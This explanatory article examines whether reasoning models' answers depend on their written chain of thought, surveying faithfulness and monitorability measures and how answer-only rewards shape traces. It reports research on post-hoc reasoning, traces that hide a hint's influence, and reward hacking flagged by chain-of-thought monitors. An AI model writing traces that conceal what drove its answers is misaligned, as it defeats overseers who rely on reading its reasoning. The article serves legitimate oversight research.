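# How reward design affects whether language models answer through their stated reasoning or around it

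## Two routes from a question to an answer

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace raises accuracy on hard problems. People can also read it to learn how the model reached its answer, but this only works if the answer came from the trace. A model can also compute its answer directly from the question and write a trace that has little effect on the answer. Which of these happens depends partly on how hard the question is and partly on what the developers rewarded during training.

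### Token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network processes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it and runs the network again. This loop produces both the reasoning trace and the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a template for its R1-Zero model that places the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Only the tags separate the two, and no second program derives the answer from the finished trace.

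Attention lets the network, while working on one token, draw on its internal results for earlier tokens. When the model writes its answer, the answer tokens can attend to either the prompt or the trace. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured where that attention goes in three small models distilled from R1. On mathematics problems, the answer tokens put substantial weight on the trace and fairly little on the question, though the question is also shorter and further back, which may explain some of the gap. Attention alone does not prove use, so the researchers also altered the network's activations at key reasoning tokens, and in a controlled setting this could flip the answer.

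A language model can do only a limited amount of computation without writing anything down. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current models, information about each token moves up through a fixed stack of layers. It can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written reasoning, which serves as working memory. Short computations don't have to. A two-step sum may well fit within the layers, and copying a number from the prompt takes even less computation.

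### The professor's guess

Suppose a prompt asks for 84 ÷ 7 × 3 and adds that a Stanford professor guessed 39. The correct answer is 36. The model writes a few lines about dividing first and then multiplying, never mentions the professor, and answers 39. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained a model on arithmetic questions with hints like this one, and describe the failure in terms of two routes from question to answer.

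On the mediated route (prompt → trace → answer), the prompt shapes the trace and the trace shapes the answer. On the direct route (prompt → answer), the model draws its answer from the prompt without using the trace. A bypass occurs when the model writes a trace but the direct route determines the answer. *CASE* (2026), a proposal for training models to stay on the mediated route, draws the same diagram and adds that the link from trace to answer may be weak. In practice, many answers will draw on both routes, because the model can still attend to the prompt while writing its answer, so the question is how much each route contributes.

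This picture leaves out the computation the network does at every position of the trace. The answer tokens can use those internal results whatever words appear there. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call this internalised reasoning. For someone reading the trace, it is equivalent to a bypass. They produced it deliberately by training a model to give correct answers after reasoning copied from an unrelated task, and they note that so far it has appeared only in heavily fine-tuned models.

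### What an unmentioned guess can mean

In a second version of the trace, the working is "84 divided by 7 is 13, and 13 times 3 is 39." The professor is still absent. Those two lines could have come about in three different ways, which people often confuse.

The guess of 39 in the prompt may have led the model to slip to 13 in its working, and the answer then followed from that slip. The trace would then leave out the guess, even though the guess affected the answer by the mediated route, through the stated reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern, which they call nudged reasoning, in a reasoning model answering multiple-choice questions. They chose 40 questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted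 answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted longer and longer portions of the trace under it, and sampled 100 continuations from each point. The more of the trace they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence was responsible for it. The word "Wait", which often marks a model going back over its steps, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

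Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reached a compatible result by separating two effects of a professor's hint. They measured how the answer changed when they added the hint but kept the trace generated without it, and how it changed when they left the hint out but used the trace generated with it. In the three smaller models they tested, traces that never mentioned the hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer on every task. The direct effect was often about as large, so the hint acted both through the trace and around it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint makes a trace incomplete but does not, on its own, show that the model bypassed the trace. That seems right, and it matters for every experiment that counts how often models mention a hint.

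A second possibility is that the model had already selected 39 before it wrote any working, and then made a slip in the working that led to 39. This is post-hoc reasoning, the plainest form of bypass. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such pre-committed answers in five small instruction-tuned models working through two-option questions. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations at the last token before the trace. On most tasks it predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main exception was logical deduction, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88, which was also the task where writing a trace improved accuracy most. When Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, the models often switched, and some traces then included false facts that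 fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, these were ordinary chat models prompted to think step by step, and the same push changed few answers in a reasoning model.

The professor's guess may also have had no effect. In that case, the model made an ordinary slip, wrote 13 and carried the error forward, so the trace is wrong but the model did use it to reach its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a mistaken trace still constrains the rest of the output by injecting errors into traces and examining what follows. Cox and colleagues ran a similar test and found that models often didn't need a trace to reach their answer but could still follow a wrong one, which blurs the line between post-hoc and used reasoning. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task.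 Yet on a task about spotting anachronisms, substituting a trace with a misleading error changed more than half the answers in every model.

A reader can't tell from the statement "84 divided by 7 is 13" alone how the model came to write it. Distinguishing the possible explanations requires experiments that change the prompt or the reasoning trace and observe how the answer responds.

### What the grader sees

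Reasoning models get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by scoring its outputs. The model samples several outputs for the same prompt, each with its own trace and answer, and a grader scores each one. An update then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats. The score can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which is how Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes DeepSeek's training on mathematics and code. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 outputs each, and the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each output with the others for the same question. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

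Developers can vary what the grader looks at, and five designs cover most of what they do.

Under answer-only grading, the reward depends on the final answer and not on the trace. An answer of 36 to the arithmetic question earns full reward whether the model worked it out or copied it from a professor who was right.

In verifiable-reward RL, the grader is a program that checks the output, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, with a small extra check that the reasoning was inside its tags.

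When rewards are based on preferences between final responses, people or another model compare the responses without seeing the traces, and the preferred response gets a higher reward. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward for the later R1 model worked this way and was based only on the final summary.

In process supervision, the grader labels or rewards each step of the trace. The line "84 divided by 7 is 13" would lower the model's reward, whatever answer came after it.

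A length penalty lowers the reward as the output grows, and computing it requires only a token count. Training normally combines it with another reward, because rewarding brevity alone would not encourage correct answers.

Answer-only grading and verifiable-reward RL overlap heavily, and writers often use the terms interchangeably. In answer-only grading, the score depends only on the answer, while verifiable-reward RL is training in which a program does the grading. Most verifiable-reward RL grades only answers, but a person or a model can grade answers too, and a program can examine a reasoning trace. DeepSeek used a program this way when R1, the successor to R1-Zero, kept mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. The company added a reward for the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. R1's training also included a safety reward based on both the trace and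 the final response, so a single model can be trained with several of these designs.

The rewards that depend only on the answer give no credit for taking the mediated route. Liu and colleagues attribute post-hoc reasoning to this gap, since training rewards an accurate answer but not the answer's dependence on the trace. In Jia and colleagues' training task, the professor's guess was correct with probability 0.75, so a model that always copied it would get about three quarters of the available reward without doing any arithmetic.

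### Reading traces to check a model

The route matters partly because developers rely on traces. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors, automated systems that read a model's trace and flag signs of misbehaviour so that somebody can block or review the output. These signs are often easy to spot. For example, models exploiting a flaw in a test have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why monitoring works. Some tasks are so long that the model has to reason in text, and on others it merely tends to. Copying a professor's guess takes no written reasoning, so a monitor looking for it depends entirely on the model's tendency to reason in text.

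Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace, human or model, can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Be Monitored* that some studies of faithfulness test whether a trace discloses what influenced the answer, while others test whether the answer depends on the trace. Monitorability varies with the reader and with what the reader is looking for. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies two of its components: legibility, meaning that a reader can follow the text, and coverage, meaning that the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the output.

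The professor's guess shows that a trace can be faithful or monitorable without being both. If the guess nudged the model into writing 13, the answer did follow from the trace, but a monitor looking for outside influence would find no sign of it. Another trace might mention that the professor said 39, which would let the monitor detect the influence, and then add a calculation that played no part in the answer.

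In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to show the same separation by experiment. In one study, models examined computer code for security flaws. Suppressing an internal direction associated with identifying a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning step influenced the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses using the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. For the main model, the jury's labels matched a human expert's 42% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common label would have matched 53% of the time. A second human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the first, so the jury's low score reflects the limits of that jury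 at least as much as those of the traces.

Their other study found the opposite pattern. A monitor correctly distinguished answers that an authority's hint had changed from those it had not, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Without such a mechanism, the faithfulness of the traces remains unverified. The monitor's success is also weak evidence that reading traces is useful, because a rule that used only the final answer did just as well.

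Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, link the problem to the reward. They treat the trace as an intermediate representation that training shapes, much like the network's activations, to help produce an output that scores well. A monitor later uses the same text for a different purpose, to predict some property of the model's behaviour. An ordinary task reward has no term to protect details that matter only to the monitor.

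## How to measure which route a model uses

Some experiments change either the question, the trace or the network's internal activations and check whether the answer changes. Others add a hint to the question and check whether the trace mentions it.

### Swapping questions and traces

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical technique that separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't. Here the cause is the question, the intermediate variable is the trace and the outcome is the answer. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to twelve language models. They took questions such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" and had GPT-4 write a variant of each, here replacing Vulcan with Neptune. With a trace for each version, they could pair either question with either trace.

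Y₀₀ is the model's accuracy with the original question and original trace. The first subscript refers to the question and the second to the trace, where 0 marks the original and 1 marks the variant. E is the average over questions.

Direct effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀]

Indirect effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁]

The direct effect is measured by swapping the question while keeping the trace, so a large value means the answer follows the question. The indirect effect is measured by swapping the trace while keeping the question, so a large value means the answer follows the trace. Paul and colleagues call the effects "natural" when the tested model wrote the traces itself and "controlled" when GPT-4 wrote them. ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now several generations old, had the following natural effects, in percentage points:

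| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions needing several facts) | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

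On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT appears to answer almost entirely through the trace, and GPT-4 appears to rely more on the question. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often treated the swapped steps as wrong and wrote correct ones. These corrections lowered its indirect effect, even though the model had used the trace, rejecting part of it and then reasoning further in text.

The two effects also can't be treated as shares of a whole, because either swap can be enough to spoil the same answer. GPT-4's effects on causal understanding, for example, add up to 77.1 points, more than its accuracy of 72.5%. The indirect effect also depends on which model wrote the trace. ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA was 15.3 points with its own traces but 2.6 with GPT-4's.

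Accuracy is a coarse measure because an answer can become much more likely without becoming the model's choice. Zaman and Srivastava therefore measured the probability of the hinted answer in their study of hints. Let p(x, c) be that probability given question x and trace c, and let x′ and c′ be the versions produced with the hint.

Natural direct effect = E[p(x′, c) − p(x, c)]

Natural indirect effect = E[p(x, c′) − p(x, c)]

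Which effect dominated depended on the kind of hint. The direct effect generally dominated when the prompt contained metadata stating the answer, and the indirect effect generally dominated when the hint was a visual pattern, with black squares marking the suggested option. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, traces written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely. The same model can favour different routes for different hints, so a single mediation figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

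### Editing the trace

A simpler approach is to edit the trace and leave the question unchanged. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each, and made several kinds of edit.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested truncation by cutting each reasoning trace after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and asking the model for an answer each time. If the answer is the same however little of the trace the model has, the removed sentences probably made no difference. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

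For each task, Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of answers that matched the full-trace answer against the share of the trace the model was given, then measured the area above the curve. A larger area means the model's answers depended on more of the trace. The area was 0.44 for AQuA and 0.02 for the easiest science questions.

In the inserted-mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. One problem asked for 24% of 30%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The area was 0.52 for AQuA and 0.07 for the easiest science questions, so the two tests ranked the tasks in nearly the same order.

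The filler test replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, some as long as the longest real trace. If the model had only needed more tokens to compute, the dots should have helped. They did not improve accuracy on any task, and accuracy fell slightly on some tasks with longer strings. This is evidence against hidden computation in that model, although it had probably seen few such strings of dots in training.

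An answer that stays the same after these edits is hard to interpret. A model that can solve a problem without a trace may still use one when it is there, so an unchanged answer after truncation shows only that the model didn't need the trace. Sensitivity to the trace also doesn't mean that the trace helped. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers were more sensitive to edits than on any other task except AQuA. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, which seems the right way to use them.

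Inserting mistakes has the same problem that affected GPT-4's mediation scores, because a model that corrects the error looks like one that ignores the trace. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, dealt with this by inserting a false step, such as one that relabeled answer option A as B and B as C, and classifying what the model wrote next. A model should keep its original conclusion if it explicitly rejected the step, and change its conclusion to match if it accepted the step. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, six reasoning models met this standard in 46% to 58% of cases on average.

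The same researchers also tested whether the final answer follows from the finished trace, which they call draft-to-answer faithfulness. They replaced the trace's conclusion with a different one, either by stating another option outright or by adding a plausible argument for it written by GPT-4o-mini. They score faithfulness in two ways. In the formulas, T′ is the edited trace and G is the explanation that many reasoning models write between the trace and the final answer.

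Draft-answer consistency = share of cases where answer(x, T′) = conclusion(T′)

Draft reliance = share of cases where answer(x, T′, G) = answer(x, T′, no explanation)

Consistency is the share of answers that match the edited trace's conclusion. Reliance is the share that stay the same when the model has to answer immediately after the trace. On GPQA, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a reliance of 84% and a consistency of 20%. It usually gave the same answer with or without further explanation after the trace, but that answer rarely matched the edited conclusion. A model that ignored its trace could score 100% on reliance, so the name is misleading, and the score is weak evidence of which route a model uses unless consistency is also high.

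Low consistency also has more than one explanation. The edited conclusion contradicts the reasoning before it, and a model that follows the earlier steps instead is still using the trace. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that overriding a wrong conclusion can improve accuracy, but they count it as a failure because someone who wants to control a model through its trace needs the answer to follow it.

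### Blocking attention and measuring gradients

Researchers have to design new text edits for each kind of task. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work on any task, and started from three properties that a faithful trace should have. P stands for the prompt, C for the trace, and A for the answer.

- **Sufficiency:** the trace contains enough information to determine the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain.
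- **Completeness:** given the trace, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can have one of these properties without the others. For instance, a post-hoc trace that argues clearly for 39 is sufficient, since anyone can get the answer from it, but it isn't necessary if the model's answer was already fixed at 39 before the trace was written.

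To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the trace to a separate reference model, q, and calculate q's uncertainty about the answer, H_q(A | C). This shows whether the trace is informative to a model other than the one that produced it.

To measure the other two properties, the researchers block parts of the network's attention. One mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, and another stops them from attending to the trace. They then compare the model's answer probabilities with and without each mask using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

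KL direct effect = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL necessity = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

A high direct effect means the answer drew on something in the prompt that the trace didn't supply. A high necessity score means the answer changed when the model couldn't access the trace.

The last two measures use gradients, which show how much a very small change in an input would change an output. For each token t, let g(t) be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network.

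Gradient direct effect = sum of g(t) over the prompt ÷ sum of g(t) over the prompt, trace and answer

Gradient necessity = sum of g(t) over the trace ÷ sum of g(t) over the prompt, trace and answer

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. They used GPQA questions on which adding a hint had changed the model's answer, and four frontier models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and the DeepSeek model's in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy measure and both gradient measures. KL necessity wrongly ranked the DeepSeek model as more faithful, because blocking the trace changed that model's answers more.

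The researchers conclude that KL necessity is biased and unreliable on its own. It is also possible that KL necessity was right and that disclosure was the wrong standard to test it against. In these examples the hint is in the prompt, so a model that openly follows hints could disclose the hint but have little need for its reasoning trace, giving the same answer without one. The check can't settle which explanation is correct. It also compares only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have had an even chance of ranking them as expected.

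KL measures have a further problem when a model is very confident, as models often are after reinforcement learning. Suppose blocking the prompt switches a model's answer from 39 to 36. If the model is 99% sure of its answer both times, the divergence is about 4.5, and if it is 99.9% sure, the divergence is about 6.9. The score rises by about half, although the behaviour is the same. In a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that the KL direct effect varied strongly and irregularly with the model's confidence, while the gradient version changed much more smoothly. They therefore use the gradient measures as their primary ones and the KL measures as a supplement. The KL measures can also give a rough estimate for models whose weights are private, if researchers use a reference model in place of the original.

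The gradient measures also have limits. They capture the effect of tiny changes, and a model may respond differently when a whole step is wrong. They are also sums over tokens, so a longer trace tends to get a larger share even if each token matters no more. This makes it harder to compare rewards that change the length of traces.

The attention masks do not remove what the network computed about the prompt at the positions of the trace. If a model used internalised reasoning to reach its answer while writing unrelated words in the trace, the answer could therefore still appear to have come through the trace.

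For tasks with a hint, Jia and colleagues also made a more direct comparison. They edited the hinted number in either the prompt or the trace, for example by flipping its sign or doubling it, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed after each edit.

Balance = (KL from trace change − KL from prompt change) ÷ (KL from trace change + KL from prompt change)

The result ranges from −1, where only the prompt matters, to 1, where only the trace does. The researchers tracked it as models trained, and it drifted towards −1 under ordinary reinforcement learning on hinted arithmetic.

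### Patching activations

Activation patching replaces a model's activations (its internal results) at chosen positions with those from a different run. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used it to build a score called the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). They ran each model once with a trace and once without. Then, one layer at a time, they copied activations from the run without a trace into the trace positions of the other run. The CoT drop is the resulting fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. The control drop is the fall when they instead patched an equal number of random positions outside the trace.

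CMI = max(0, CoT drop − control drop) ÷ (CoT drop + control drop)

A CoT drop of 0.6 and a control drop of 0.2 give an index of 0.5. The researchers set the index to zero when both drops are tiny, and they set a minimum value for the denominator, because dividing by a very small number would turn noise into a large score.

On StrategyQA, the trace usually mattered in only a few layers. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained specifically for reasoning, had an average index of 0.082. The larger phi-4, which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe as lacking that training, had 0.0065, and Qwen3-4B had zero at all 36 layers. On mathematics problems, the index tended to be higher when the solution needed several steps, which fits the view of the trace as working memory. However, the evidence is thin because each plotted layer profile covers only 20 questions, and two unrelated models, phi-2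 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical figures in every column of the results, which may be a copying error.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues define bypass as 1 minus the index, so Qwen3-4B gets the maximum bypass score at every layer. They also warn against treating a low index as evidence of bypass. Attention moves information between positions, so by a given layer the network may already have copied the relevant information from the trace to other positions. Patching the trace positions at that layer then has no effect, even though the answer depended on the trace.

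This warning explains a low score in the later layers better than it explains zeros throughout, but the formula can produce a zero in other ways. If a model depends heavily on both the trace and the question, the two drops may be equal and cancel out. If the trace led the model away from the reference answer, patching it would make that answer more likely, and the formula counts this as no drop. A high index is therefore fairly good evidence that the model used the trace at that layer, but a low index doesn't establish whether it did.

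### Hint tests and detection scores

A hint test needs no access to the model's internals. The researcher asks a question with and without a suggested answer and keeps the cases where the model switches to the suggestion. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning trace. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases where the model acknowledges the hint.

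The results depend heavily on the judge that decides whether a trace mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. When few traces mention a hint, a judge can reach high overall agreement mostly by marking traces as not mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main comparisons on traces that contained no hint-related words, and their findings held.

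Models sample their answers, so a model may also give the hinted answer by chance in a run where the hint had no influence. In 2025, Guan and colleagues proposed the g-mean² score, which uses many runs of each question to account for this. Fu and colleagues define it using the following quantities (D and S are simplified labels).

- p₁ is the share of runs with the hint that end in the hinted answer, and p₀ is the same share without the hint.
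- R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ is the smallest share of the hinted answers in the first group that the hint can have caused.
- D is the share of those hinted answers for which a monitor reading the trace reports that the hint had an influence.
- S₁ is the share of runs with the hint but a different answer in which the monitor correctly reports nothing, and S₀ is the equivalent for runs without the hint.

Credited detection = min(1, D ÷ R)

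g-mean² = credited detection × √(S₁ × S₀)

The score runs from 0 to 1. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a monitor scores 0 if it always or never raises a flag. The formula divides by R because nobody can tell which answers the hint caused. If the hint caused at least two thirds of them, a monitor that flags any two thirds gets full credit.

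Fu and colleagues show that this credit is the most favourable figure consistent with the data. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. Then p₁ is 0.6, p₀ is 0.2 and R is two thirds, so the hint caused at least 40 of the 60 hinted answers. If the monitor flags 30 of those 60, D is 0.5.

In the best case, all 30 flags fall on the 40 answers that the hint caused, and the monitor has caught 75% of them. In the worst case, 20 of the flags fall on the 20 answers that the model would have given anyway. Only 10 are then left for the 40 that matter, and the monitor has caught 25%. The general bounds on this true detection rate, which Fu and colleagues call causal recall, are:

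max(0, (D + R − 1) ÷ R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, D ÷ R)

With the numbers above, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and g-mean² uses 0.75. Running the model more often doesn't narrow this range, because more runs give a better count of the answers but don't show which ones the hint caused. The range shrinks to a single value when p₀ is zero, so the most informative hints point to answers that the model never gives without the hint.

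The choice of bound can determine whether a model's score appears to rise or fall. After one form of training, Qwen3.5-4B's score on logic questions, on a 0-to-100 scale, rose by 12.45 points with the upper bound and fell by 6.22 with the lower bound.

Scores are only meaningful for questions on which the hint clearly changes the answer. If the hinted answer appears in 50% of runs with the hint and 48% without it, R is only 0.04, and a monitor gets full credit for detection by flagging one hinted answer in 25. Studies also calculate g-mean² differently, so their scores may not be comparable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes it as the product of the detection rate and the rate of correct silence, while Fu and colleagues exclude runs without a hint from the second factor in their own experiments.

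### The dispute over omitted hints

Hint tests are the main evidence for the claim that traces are often unfaithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that a low disclosure rate indicates unfaithful reasoning, but that a high rate does not guarantee faithful reasoning, because the trace may leave out other influences and steps unrelated to the hint may have had no effect on the answer.

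Zaman and Srivastava accept the second point but reject the first. They argue in a 2026 ACL conference paper that a trace has to leave things out because it compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences. In three small chat models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of traces unfaithful, and the researchers ran other tests on those same traces.

Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Another test, unlearning, adjusts a model's weights until it forgets one step of the reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. These results show that the hint test and the other tests disagree. They are weaker evidence that models use their traces, because in many settings most answers stayed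 the same when dots replaced the trace. The unlearning test also compares answers that the model gives without a trace, so it shows that the model's stored knowledge of a step mattered, not that the written step did.

Zaman and Srivastava then asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 traces per question and calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

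faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, increasing k made little difference for any of the three models.

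The researchers see the rise as a sign that the traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the measure rises with k, the number of traces sampled, whenever the rate of mention is above zero. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would already be about 0.9. A rate close to zero would produce a nearly flat line. Zaman and Srivastava discuss a version of this worry and argue that the difference between hints is evidence against it, but different rates of mention could also explain that difference. In addition, a monitor normally has only one trace to read.

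Zaman and Srivastava's mediation results are better evidence that a model can leave a hint out of its stated reasoning without having bypassed that reasoning. They still consider the hint test useful for checking whether a model reports a known influence on its answer, which matters to developers who rely on monitors.

### Which measures test routing

A measure tests routing if it shows whether the answer depends on the trace, the prompt or both. If it shows only whether the trace mentions an influence, it tests disclosure. Two of the measures above test neither on their own.

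| Measure | What researchers change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect effects | The question or the trace | Routing |
| Truncation, inserted mistakes, filler | The trace | Routing |
| Draft-answer consistency | The trace's conclusion | Routing |
| Draft reliance | The explanation after the trace | Whether the model reasons further after the trace |
| Entropy, H_q(A \| C) | Nothing | Whether the trace is enough to predict the answer |
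| KL and gradient measures | Attention, or tiny changes to tokens | Routing |
| CoT Mediation Index | Activations at trace positions | Routing, one layer at a time |
| Disclosure rate | A hint in the prompt | Disclosure |
| g-mean² | A hint in the prompt | Disclosure, as judged by a particular monitor |

Measures within the same group can also disagree. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different faithfulness measures gave different results on the same data. Some studies therefore report more than one kind of measure. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, for example, reports both g-mean² and a test of whether the answer depends on the trace. If a study reports only disclosure, a change in disclosure after training may mean that the model answers by a different route, or only that it describes the same route differently.

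## How a reward on the answer reaches the reasoning

Even when the grader checks only the answer, training also changes the reasoning trace, because the update applies the same score to every token in the trace and the answer.

### One score for every token

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models with a simple form of GRPO that makes this easy to follow. The grader gives each output i in the group sampled for a prompt P a reward Rᵢ that depends only on the prompt and the answer. The output's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average:

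Advᵢ = Rᵢ − average reward of the group

Let π be the probability that the model assigns to a token, given the text before it. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that token more likely. Each output contributes the following to the update:

Advᵢ × sum over all tokens of ∇ log π(token | P, earlier tokens)

Every token belongs to either the trace, C, or the answer, so the sum splits into two parts:

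Trace term = Advᵢ × sum over trace tokens of ∇ log π(trace token | P, earlier trace tokens)

Answer term = Advᵢ × sum over answer tokens of ∇ log π(answer token | P, C, earlier answer tokens)

The same advantage multiplies both terms. If it is positive, the update makes every token of the trace more likely, including any that had nothing to do with the answer.

As an illustration, suppose the professor guesses 36 for 84 ÷ 7 × 3, which is correct, and the model samples these four outputs:

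| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 ÷ 7 = 12, 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 84 ÷ 7 = 13, 13 × 3 = 39 | 36 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 84 ÷ 7 = 12, 12 × 3 = 36 | 39 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 84 ÷ 7 = 13, 13 × 3 = 39 | 39 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the second output, the model made a mistake in its working and then answered with the professor's number. The update reinforces the false "13" in that output as strongly as the correct "12" in the first. It also discourages the correct working in the third output, because that output ended in a wrong answer.

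But across the whole group, the pushes on "12" and "13" cancel out, and the model learns only to answer 36. In general, because the model samples each token from its own probabilities, the average push on a word is zero if the choice of that word doesn't affect the reward. A step that raises the chance of a correct answer becomes more likely on average, so grading only the answer can still improve the reasoning. Each update uses only a few samples, however, so a useless phrase can also become more likely by chance. The trace and the answer also come from the same weights, so a change that improves the answer can alter the trace.

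The original version of GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), divides each token's contribution by the length of the output and adds a pull towards a reference model, usually the model that training started from:

Weight on a token = (Advᵢ + β × (π_ref ÷ π − 1)) ÷ length of output i

Here π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives the token, and β sets the strength of the pull. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.1, the pull adds β to the advantage. If the probabilities are swapped, the pull subtracts β ÷ 2. This version also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book, explains that each token in an output still gets the same advantage.

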